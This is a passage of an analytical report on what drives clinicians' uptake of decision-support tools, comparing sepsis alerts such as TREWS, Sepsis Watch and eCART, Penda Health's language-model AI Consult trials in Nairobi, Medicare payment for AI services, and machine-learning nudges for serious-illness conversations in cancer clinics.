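An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die on quiet units, where staff answer 90% of alerts promptly, and 20% die on overwhelmed units, where staff answer half promptly. Suppose also that a prompt answer does not affect survival. With 1,000 patients on each kind of unit, 190 of the 1,400 patients with prompt answers die (13.6%), as do 110 of the 600 with late answers (18.3%). Prompt answers would appear to reduce deaths by 26%, even though they had no effect.

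The researchers adjusted for as many such differences as they could, so the real bias is probably smaller. But hospital records give only a rough idea of how stretched a team was on a given night.

The antibiotic data have a similar weakness, because a doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than one who doesn't, with or without a useful alert. Henry and colleagues found that the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed sepsis within three hours than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. The difference was 1.12 hours when they compared alerts answered promptly, whatever the answer, with unanswered ones.

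Stronger evidence on patient outcomes is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, but only three measured patient outcomes in practice. One of the three studied TREWS, and only one of the other two was randomised.

The people who evaluated TREWS also had a financial interest in it. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system, and was its chief executive when the results came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts*. Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins are entitled to a share of the revenue, and the university owns part of the company. The 89% comes from system logs and is hard to get badly wrong, but the mortality result depends much more on the researchers' choices of whom to compare and what to adjust for.

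### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital's emergency department started using Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis within four hours, without giving reasons. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team put accuracy ahead of explanations, partly because doctors treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause. The paper also points out that doctors rely on lab tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. Staff got a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that listed the model's accuracy and proper uses and warned that the model did not explain high scores.

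The scores go to a rapid response nurse, one of a team that helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. An app on her tablet shows a red card for a patient at high risk and a black card for one who already meets the criteria for sepsis. The doctors don't see the app. The nurse phones the senior emergency doctor about each patient with a red or black card. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, she uses the tablet to check that staff complete each step on time.

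Duke chose this arrangement because an earlier alert had failed. That alert used the National Early Warning Score, which is simple enough to work out by hand. It produced over 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses used Sepsis Watch continuously throughout a six-month pilot. Duke extended it to two community hospitals in June 2019. The paper doesn't report how many of the required calls to doctors the nurses made or how often the doctors agreed with them. Making the calls was part of the nurses' job, so continuous use is weak evidence that the doctors found them worth answering.

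For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The doctors seemed less keen on the tool. They complained of missed cases and false alarms, while the nurses thought it was accurate. One doctor said that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after every order for blood cultures. Another described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when they contained nothing new. Even so, doctors said that calls got their attention and tired them less than pop-ups, which they were more likely to ignore. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, so the findings may be too favourable.

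The missing explanations did cause trouble. When doctors asked why the tool had flagged patients who didn't look septic, the nurses couldn't tell them. "Obviously, I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way," one nurse said. Nurses were uncomfortable calling about a high-risk patient when the chart held little information, so they sometimes waited for more and lost some of the time the early warning had given them.

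Nurses also found a way around the lack of explanations. Before calling the doctor, they read the patient's symptoms, lab results and doctors' notes so that they could discuss the case. The designers hadn't planned this step, but it meant the doctor got a clinical argument from a colleague, though not an account of what the model had done. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable even if a model's results don't, and that it takes considerable work to turn those results into an explainable decision.

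The model also prompted only some of the calls. In a silent test before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis, and the model rated about seven more as high risk. The criteria are fixed rules that a nurse can check against the chart, so perhaps two thirds of the calls didn't depend on the unexplained score. Sepsis Watch is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that clinicians will accept an opaque model.

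It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Duke registered a before-and-after study but doesn't seem to have published the results. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the figures it cites, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from before the launch.

### eCART at Yale

eCART predicts whether a patient on a ward will get worse from any cause, for example by needing intensive care. Yale New Haven Health adopted it after comparing six early warning scores. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers 362,926 patient encounters, eCART was the most accurate of the six. At the high-risk threshold, it gave a median of 11 hours' warning, compared with one hour for Epic's own deterioration score. The National Early Warning Score,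 which needs no computer, gave eight hours and was more accurate than two of the three AI scores. The study's first author, Dana Edelson, co-founded AgileMD, which sells eCART.

When a patient's score rises, the nurse opens a checklist, which Yale calls a pathway. Its steps are to take vital signs more often, screen the patient for sepsis and record how worried she is. Doctors and rapid response nurses have their own pathways. According to AgileMD, Yale's nurses complete the sepsis screen, the worry assessment or both for over 90% of patients with raised scores, whereas staff had acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis alerts. A Yale nurse practitioner said the new system was the first deterioration tool in more than ten years that everyone had adopted.

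The two percentages aren't comparable, because the 90% counts patients and the 13% counts alerts. Yale also tracks whether staff complete the pathways, so a nurse may fill in a form because her manager will check it. There seems to be no published evaluation of how Yale's staff use eCART. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* tested the current version at 21 hospitals in four states, including Connecticut, where Yale is. It compared the accuracy of scores but didn't study how staff used them.

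### Comparing the three

| | TREWS | Sepsis Watch | eCART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Caught 82% of sepsis cases; 25% of flagged patients had sepsis | AUROC of 0.94 in a test before launch; positive predictive value of 20% for high-risk patients | Best of six scores at predicting deterioration; about 40% of flagged patients had sepsis, according to Yale |
| Reasons shown | Patient's data, with the most important items starred | None from the model; nurses read the chart | AgileMD mentions none |
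| Who gets the result | Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants; nurses can check first | A rapid response nurse, who phones the doctor | Ward nurses, doctors and rapid response nurses |
| Expected response | Confirm or dismiss, but not compulsory | A phone call about every flagged patient | Sepsis screen and worry assessment, with completion tracked |
| Local involvement | Staff training, local champions and a threshold set for each hospital | Staff helped design the model, app and workflow | Yale chose the score and adapted the pathways |
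| Measured use | 89% of flagged patients evaluated, 73% within three hours | Continuous use during a six-month pilot; no percentage | Over 90% of flagged patients, according to the vendor |

TREWS and Sepsis Watch kept their users for months, and TREWS probably for longer, without fully explaining their output. Both replaced alerts that used simple rules clinicians could have checked by hand. Staff disliked the old alert at the TREWS hospital and mostly cancelled the one at Duke, then accepted successors that were harder to understand. If opacity were the main reason clinicians abandon tools, we would expect them to have preferred the simpler alerts.

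However, the hospitals changed much more than the model. Duke moved the alerts from a pop-up to a phone call, gave them to a different group of staff and spent about 8,000 staff hours on the project, roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Johns Hopkins replaced a pop-up with an icon, trained staff and had developers attend staff meetings. Any of these changes could have increased use enough to outweigh a real loss from opacity.

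Accuracy is plausibly part of the explanation, since a larger share of alerts were right with TREWS than with the Epic model at Michigan. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest alert in Philadelphia was right about as often as TREWS and fired less often, yet few doctors there found it helpful. Mirugwe considers clinicians' involvement in the design a major reason TREWS did better than the Epic model, but acknowledges that the two also differed in training data, setting and institutional support. Involvement could improve the tool, make staff more patient with its faults, or simply be a sign that the hospital is willing to spend money on the project.

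TREWS gives some reasons for its alerts, so we can't use it to settle whether explanations matter. In their study of the logs, Henry and colleagues suggest that showing the context of an alert may have increased its use. In the interviews, clinicians didn't regard understanding the model as a main reason for using it. Both could be true if clinicians want to see the relevant facts about the patient but don't care how the model combined them.

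These tools are also well known partly because they succeeded, and most of the evidence comes from their developers or sellers. Other results are less impressive. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses in two emergency departments reported telling a doctor about their concern in about 55% of cases. Sepsis deaths still fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospitals introduced the tool, although this was a before-and-after comparison.

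Unexplained alerts may also create work that doesn't show up in usage figures. At Duke, the model didn't include reasons for its alerts, so nurses kept the tool in use by searching charts for them. A hospital that can't spare nurses for this would have to leave the work to the doctors who receive the alerts, and they may not have time.

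## Does changing the workflow change how much a tool is used?

Johns Hopkins and Duke changed too much at once to show how much the workflow alone mattered. Reviews of older decision-support systems, most of which followed fixed rules, provide initial evidence. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) covered 70 studies, and the systems significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials. Four of the 15 features examined independently predicted success: giving advice automatically as part of the clinician's normal work, recommending an action instead of only assessing the patient, giving the advice when and where the clinician made the decision, and using a computer to generate it.

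The evidence was strongest for automatic delivery, where clinicians get advice without having to ask for it. For example, an assistant might clip a printed reminder to the patient's file. Kawamoto and colleagues report a P value below 0.00001 for automatic delivery, compared with about 0.02 for recommending an action.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) covered 162 randomised trials, more than twice as many as the earlier review. Systems that showed advice inside the electronic chart or ordering screen were less likely to succeed than systems that delivered it in other ways, with an odds ratio of 0.37. If half of the other systems succeeded, about 27% of those inside the record did. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier review, because a pop-up in the chart is automatic and appears where clinicians make decisions.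 The reason may be that alerts compete for attention. A slip of paper on a file might be the only reminder a doctor sees that hour, whereas the primary care clinicians in New York were getting more than 4,000 electronic reminders a year.

Supplying reasons for the advice did not predict success in either analysis. Requiring clinicians to explain why they overrode the advice looked more promising. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems with this requirement were more likely to succeed, although the estimate was very imprecise (an odds ratio of 11, with a plausible range from 2 to 64), and Kawamoto and colleagues found direct experimental support for it.

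Both reviews mainly compared different systems with each other, and hospitals that deliver advice automatically may also train their staff better, which could explain part of the difference. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* avoids this problem by including only studies that compared decision support with and without a particular feature. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, cite it, along with Kawamoto's review, as evidence that clinicians follow advice more when it appears automatically than when they have to request it. But better practice doesn't necessarily mean higher uptake. In 2022, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, noted that low uptake might explain why these systems often fail and that nobody had studied uptake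 systematically.

### AI Consult on request

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried delivering a similar tool both ways. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about four years and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's AI Consult sends visit notes to an OpenAI language model, which looks for mistakes and gaps.

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to ask for this feedback by clicking a button in the health record and choosing a detailed consult of several paragraphs, a summary of at most one paragraph, or a treatment plan. In September, Penda added a fourth option, comments on the notes. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months.

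The software hardly changed during those months, so a better design can't explain the rise. Seven of the staff Obong’o and colleagues interviewed described early fear or scepticism, including worries that the tool would replace them. Penda ran several training sessions, local champions promoted the tool, and colleagues helped each other. Any of these could have increased use, but use might also have risen over time as people heard about the tool or got used to it. Every clinic had the tool, so there was no comparison group to show how much use would have risen without the training.

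Use also varied widely between clinics with the same software. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that in September 2024 clinicians used the software in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another. Korom and colleagues put adoption of this version at about 60% of visits. Their figure may differ because they counted a later period or different kinds of visit.

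Clinicians strongly preferred short answers. Penda had written the summary option because early users found the feedback too long for a busy clinic, and the summary accounted for 61% of all uses. The detailed consult's share fell from 16% in February to under 9% in September because use of the summary grew much faster. Clinicians still chose the detailed consult by itself 1,731 times in September, up from 305 in February, so Obong’o and colleagues go too far when they describe it as "almost completely abandoned" by the end.

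The detailed consult explained more: it discussed alternative diagnoses and usually included a teaching point. Its small share suggests that most clinicians prefer a short answer to a full discussion when they have a patient in front of them. They may still have wanted reasons, since a one-paragraph summary can include one, and some clinicians kept the detailed version for difficult cases or learning.

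Clinicians often asked for advice without acting on it. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the detailed consult. The reviewers judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines and 86% were helpful, yet clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the visits. If clinicians used the tool in 47% of visits and changed something in 38% of those, it affected about 18% of all visits. This estimate is rough because clinicians who chose the summary may have behaved differently. Following the advice more often could also have caused harm. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of them.

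Obong’o and colleagues warn designers against relying on clinicians to ask for help. Some of the clinicians they interviewed saved the tool for complex or unclear cases. That may often be sensible, but a clinician who has overlooked something will often think the case is simple and won't ask for help.

### AI Consult in the background

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, and clicks elsewhere, the model checks everything she has written so far. It returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action. A green tick means the model flagged no problems. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, although she can still keep her plan.

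Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool's alert helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She probably would not have asked the earlier version of the tool about a cold. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time.

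Penda had to experiment to find the right moment for the advice. At first, it planned to run the check only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and taking it back was uncomfortable. Checking too early was no better, because the model commented on unfinished notes. In one early test, acknowledging a red alert about one part of the record triggered a check of the next part while the clinician was still typing, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed this and also made the model more lenient about missing details of a patient's history, which had been setting off too many red alerts.

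The green tick came from testing too. Without it, clinicians waited to see whether an alert was on its way.

Speed was just as important. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because clinicians were more likely to use feedback that came quickly. Responses still slowed badly when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda had to rewrite the software to get the average below three seconds. Over the study, the model returned about 7.6 responses per visit. If a clinician waited three seconds for each one, she would lose about 23 seconds per visit. At 20 seconds each, she would lose two and a half minutes, a large part of a visit that typically lasted 13 minutes without the tool.

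Some of the timing problems came from the clinicians' own habits. A few wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the model checked the prescription too late for them to change it. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit, which for some was a major change in how they worked.

### Design, training or time?

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The model also checked the other half's notes without showing them the results, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. Their main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", those where the model's last check of at least one part of the record was still red.

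At first, automatic delivery had very little effect. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, even though Penda's review found the red alerts generally sound. The model already gave a reason with every alert, so missing reasons are an unlikely explanation. Some clinicians may never have seen the alerts, because the system was slow and the red pop-ups did not always appear. In one visit from this period, the model produced several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen, who later died. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

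Penda then improved the tool's speed and reliability, and in March began a campaign to get clinicians to use it. Champions at each clinic coached their colleagues, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and clinicians learned how their response rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

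Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%. In the group without the tool, about 84% of the visits that started red also ended red. At that rate, clinicians with the tool would have left about 29% of visits in red instead of 20%. So roughly half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from fixing problems after an alert, and the other half from avoiding them. This estimate is approximate because a visit that starts without a red alert can get one later, but it suggests that counting only answered alerts would miss much of the tool's effect.

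Clinical errors followed a similar pattern. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the fixes and campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The comparison group makes it unlikely that the season or some general change at Penda caused the improvement. It's unclear how much came from better software and how much from coaching, because the two were introduced within weeks of each other while clinicians were also becoming more familiar with the tool. The ranges of uncertainty for the two periods also overlap, so chance could account for part of the difference. Penda could have separated the effects of software and coaching by making the software faster everywhere and starting the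 coaching at only half of the clinics. Ochsner's redesign of its sepsis alert had a similar problem because it changed several features at once.

Automatic delivery was therefore not enough by itself, at least while it was slow and unreliable. Coaching may not have been enough either, because the first version had training and champions and still went unused in about half of visits. Most likely, both were needed. Even with both, the tenth of clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

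The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record, which is a weakness. A clinician who knows that managers are watching her red alerts could learn to write notes that don't trigger alerts, without examining patients any better. Clinicians with the tool did write longer notes, and errors fell most in history-taking, where the notes matter most. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

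A later randomised trial was more independent, though some of the people who ran it also worked for Penda. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 clinical officers who had the background version with 51 who did not, between April and July 2025. Among 1,000 red alerts examined in detail, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An expert panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Many clinicians who followed the advice partly may have left out something important.

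Clinicians fully followed 20% of the red alerts, or 77% if we count partial compliance. Neither figure is comparable to the first version's 47%, which is the share of visits in which a clinician asked for advice. The background version is designed to check every visit, so its complete coverage doesn't show whether clinicians want it.

The trial did not find that the tool benefited patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful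 difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

The background version may also have slowed clinicians down. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which would mean about one patient fewer per hour. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have got faster with practice, or the researchers may have measured the visits differently. Either way, clinicians responded more to the tool in March and April 2025 even though their visits were longer, so a tool doesn't have to save time to be used.

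All of this happened within about six months of the new version's launch, and Penda is unusually good at introducing software. It had built an earlier system of fixed rules, and within a year of introducing that system, alongside other efforts to improve care, its clinicians were following guidelines more than 90% of the time. A clinic without that experience might get much less from the same tool.

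### Sending the alert to someone else

A hospital can also change who receives an alert. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of getting seriously worse. When a score reaches 60, the system texts the hospital's rapid response team. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group chose this team over the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor to avoid delays and reduce the burden on those clinicians. Duke made a similar choice with Sepsis Watch.

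A study led by Thomas Nahass, an intensive care doctor at the group, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that after the system was introduced, the share of hospital stays in which someone called the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

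The model's accuracy is unlikely to explain this. In Edelson's comparison of six warning scores, eCART performed best and the Epic index was one of the worst, with an AUROC of 0.81, below even the simple National Early Warning Score (0.83). If the hospitals' figures are right, a mediocre score that reaches people whose job is to respond can change what they do. But the effect was limited. Even with automatic texts, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded call-out, although team members may have checked some of those patients without recording a call-out.

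The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to the texts alone. For every 1,000 high-risk stays, there were 122 more call-outs and 45 fewer deaths. If the extra call-outs accounted for the whole difference, about one in three would have saved a life. The risk-adjusted reduction was smaller, an 18% cut in the odds of death, but would still mean roughly one life saved for every four extra call-outs. Other improvements in care, or differences between the patients treated before and after, probably contributed. The group credits staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notification together.

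The text message also gives the main reason for the alert, so this does not test the workflow change on its own. The hospitals could have done that by leaving the reason out of half of the messages, but there is no sign that they did.

RWJBarnabas could get a better estimate of the system's effect from its own records. Patients who score 59 are much like those who score 60, but only a score of 60 triggers a text, so a large difference in what happens to the two groups would probably be due to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, at one academic hospital with the same Epic index. There, the alert came with a workflow that nurses and doctors shared, so the method would measure the combined effect of the alert and the workflow.

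### Tools outside the record

Many doctors use tools that sit outside the health record, which suggests that fitting a tool into the record isn't essential. The best-known example is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers medical questions with citations to the literature. Its developer said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used it. They have to open a separate website or app and type in a question, which is the sort of extra step that supposedly makes clinicians abandon tools.

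Part of the contrast arises because some figures count users and others count visits. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and looks up something about two of them counts as a daily user, but she uses the tool in only 10% of visits. AI Consult's share of visits was far higher, even when it reached only 47%. The Mayo clinicians' light use of ChatGPT Enterprise also suggests that people counted as users may not use a tool much.

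The popularity of these tools is still evidence against the idea that technical integration matters most. AI Consult's first version was fully integrated. Clinicians could open it from the record with one click and didn't have to retype the patient's data, but they used it in only 4% of visits at first. Integration even caused some problems, because the tool stopped working whenever the record did, and nine of the staff interviewed complained about this dependence.

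The time a tool takes probably matters less than what it replaces. Thirteen of Penda's staff said the first version saved time they would otherwise have spent getting second opinions, and one described walking from room to room to find a colleague. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot avoids a longer search through journals or guidelines. She already wants the answer, so even a minute of typing can be worthwhile. A sepsis alert usually gives a nurse information she hasn't asked for, and dealing with it takes time from her other work.

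This suggests that speed and usefulness matter more than integration when a clinician knows she needs help. But the reference tools also cite sources, and some doctors may prefer them because they can check the answers. So their popularity also fits the opacity account, and usage figures can't show whether doctors choose them for their sources or their speed.

A separate tool is much less useful for mistakes that a clinician doesn't know she is making. Njeri could have learned from a chatbot what a fast heart rate in an infant might mean, but she thought the boy had a cold and had no reason to ask.

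## How much do incentives and obligations matter?

Penda's campaign also gave clinicians a new reason to respond to alerts by letting them compare their response rates with their colleagues'. Feedback, money and rules can change how much people use a tool even if its accuracy, explanations and timing stay the same. But a hospital's reasons for buying a tool differ from a clinician's reasons for using it.

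A hospital may buy a tool because an insurer pays for it, or to improve its scores on quality measures, such as how promptly it treats sepsis. It may also switch on a tool because its health record system includes it, as with the Epic Sepsis Model. There is little evidence on how much quality measures or bundling affect these decisions. A nurse is more likely to care about how long an alert takes to deal with, what her manager will see and whether anyone will blame her for a mistake.

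A hospital's interests can conflict with those of its clinicians. Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $10 each time it runs cancer-detection software on a mammogram, and the software costs $4 a scan. At 100 scans a day, the hospital makes $600 a day whether or not the radiologist studies the software's marks, so it has a reason to keep running the software. But if checking the marks properly takes her an extra 100 minutes and she gets none of the money, the payment gives her no reason to do it.

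### Paying for mammography software

Something similar seems to have happened with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

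Better results don't explain this growth. In a comparison of 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of CAD's adoption, lists profitability among the factors that encouraged its use and radiologists' less favourable opinions among the barriers.

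Payment was probably not the only cause, because hospitals were also replacing film with digital images, which are easier to run through software. The figures also count a mammogram as read with CAD even if the radiologist dismissed every mark at a glance, as many did in the breast department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, according to a Medical Xpress report on mammography AI (2022). Comparing CAD use before and after that date would help test whether payment had sustained it.

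### What insurance claims show

In 2018, Medicare began paying for CT fractional flow reserve, a newer AI tool that analyzes heart scans and dominates the private insurance claims described earlier. Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, found that yearly Medicare claims for the tool rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022, and the number of hospitals billing for it rose from 66 to 323.

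Even so, only 17% of the hospitals that performed the necessary heart scans ever billed Medicare for the analysis. The median hospital that billed for it did so only 30 times in five years. Of the patients who had a diagnostic scan, 2.2% had the analysis, although many of the others may not have needed it. Medicare's payment was available to all of these hospitals, so it can't explain why some adopted the tool and others didn't. The hospitals that adopted it were larger, were more likely to be profitable, and had more cardiac intensive care beds. Zink and colleagues say they can't determine how the payment affected use because they had no comparison group without it.

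Payment has had a less visible effect on the use of software that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage. This software got its own billing code in 2021, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening. The code did not exist for the first two of those years. The payment may also be too small. Medicare's national rate was about $45 in 2021, and some researchers argue that clinics could lose money on every patient they screen.

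A billing code does not guarantee payment either. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* explains that the temporary codes given to many new AI services let insurers record their use without committing to pay for them. By mid-2023, 16 AI procedures had codes of their own, but only four had more than 1,000 claims in a database covering a large share of US insurance claims. Most of the codes were less than two years old, so some of the other 12 procedures may have needed more time.

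Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of 83,392 AI services that radiologists billed to Medicare between 2018 and 2023. Medicare denied 52.6% of the claims. The yearly figures imply that it accepted about 78% from 2019 to 2022 but only 32% in 2023. Radiologists submitted 53,586 claims in 2023, nearly twice the total for the previous four years. They may have used AI more because Medicare had been paying for it, or they may have started billing for services that Medicare didn't cover. If payment is the main incentive, use should have fallen after 2023 as the refusals came in.

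Sepsis scores and ambient scribes spread through US hospitals mostly without separate payments, so hospitals don't need such payments to install a tool. It is unclear whether paying for a sepsis alert would make nurses respond to it more often. A hospital paid for each alert might even have a reason to lower the threshold and send more of them.

### Feedback and reminders for cancer clinicians

The best evidence on clinicians' own incentives comes from a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. It aimed to get clinicians to hold more serious-illness conversations, in which they ask patients what they understand about their illness and what matters most to them. Many patients die without having one, partly because oncologists overestimate how long their patients will live.

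Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, describe an intervention for 78 clinicians that combined a model with several kinds of encouragement:

- **A weekly email** told each clinician how many of these conversations she had recorded in the past four weeks and how she compared with her peers.
- **A list of patients**, linked from the email, named up to six people with appointments the following week whom the model gave the highest risk of dying within 180 days. Nobody with a risk below 10% appeared on it.
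- **A text message** on the morning of the appointment reminded her to consider having the conversation. She received it unless she had opted out for that patient or someone had recorded a conversation in the past two months.

Clinicians learned very little about why the model had chosen a patient. The list described patients as those "who may benefit" from a conversation and showed who had last held one with each patient, and when. The published description of the list mentions neither the risk score nor any reasons for the prediction.

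*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 20,506 patients. The clinics started the intervention in random order over 16 weeks, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. The team then followed all the clinics until week 40.

| Patients' predicted risk | Visits with a recorded conversation before | Visits with a recorded conversation after |
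|---|---|---|
| High | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Not high | 0.9% | 3.0% |

These results show that clinicians can respond to a model that gives no explanation for its predictions. However, the true effect may be smaller than the fourfold rise suggests. After adjustment for the clinic and the time period, the odds of a conversation with a high-risk patient were 2.62 times as high with the intervention, which would raise a rate of 3.4% to about 8%. An earlier analysis at 16 weeks had found an adjusted increase of 11.6 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The last 24 weeks had no comparison group because every clinic had the intervention.

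### Which part worked?

It is hard to credit the model with the whole increase. At the earlier rates, clinicians would have recorded about 360 conversations during the intervention, but they recorded 1,262. About 520 of the roughly 900 extra conversations were with patients whom the model had not rated as high risk. The text messages did not cover those patients, but the conversation counts in the emails included everyone. The emails might therefore have caused this part of the increase, or, as Manz and colleagues suggest, clinicians might have become more used to thinking about how long their patients had to live.

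For about a year before the trial, however, all of these clinicians had already received weekly emails comparing their numbers with their colleagues', and those still waiting for the intervention continued to get them. Conversations remained rare throughout. The trial therefore tested a redesigned email, the list and the texts together. Manz and colleagues say they can't separate their effects, but suspect that sending reminders by default had the largest effect.

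A later trial at the same cancer centre, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), tested one of the parts separately with 163 clinicians and 4,450 high-risk patients. All the clinicians got text reminders, and a randomly chosen group also got weekly comparisons with their peers. Some patients, also chosen at random, received a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation.

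| Added to the text reminders | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Peer comparison | 11.5% |
| Patient questionnaire | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Peer comparison had no detectable effect by itself, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The combination may have helped, though the result was barely statistically significant. The trial also doesn't show that feedback would fail at a hospital where clinicians had never received any.

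The 11.2% figure also suggests that clinicians were responding less to text reminders by 2021 and 2022. If they had still been recording conversations at 13.5% of visits, a patient with three visits in six months would have had about a 35% chance of at least one recorded conversation. But this is weak evidence of a decline, because the second trial included more clinics and different patients.

Neither trial tested explanations, but Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, thinks they would help. He told Relias Media, in *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, that a small number of physicians who "really bought into the intervention" accounted for most of the increase. Others doubted the model because it flagged patients they didn't consider high-risk. He believes clinicians need to know why the model makes a prediction, and that telling them would increase its impact.

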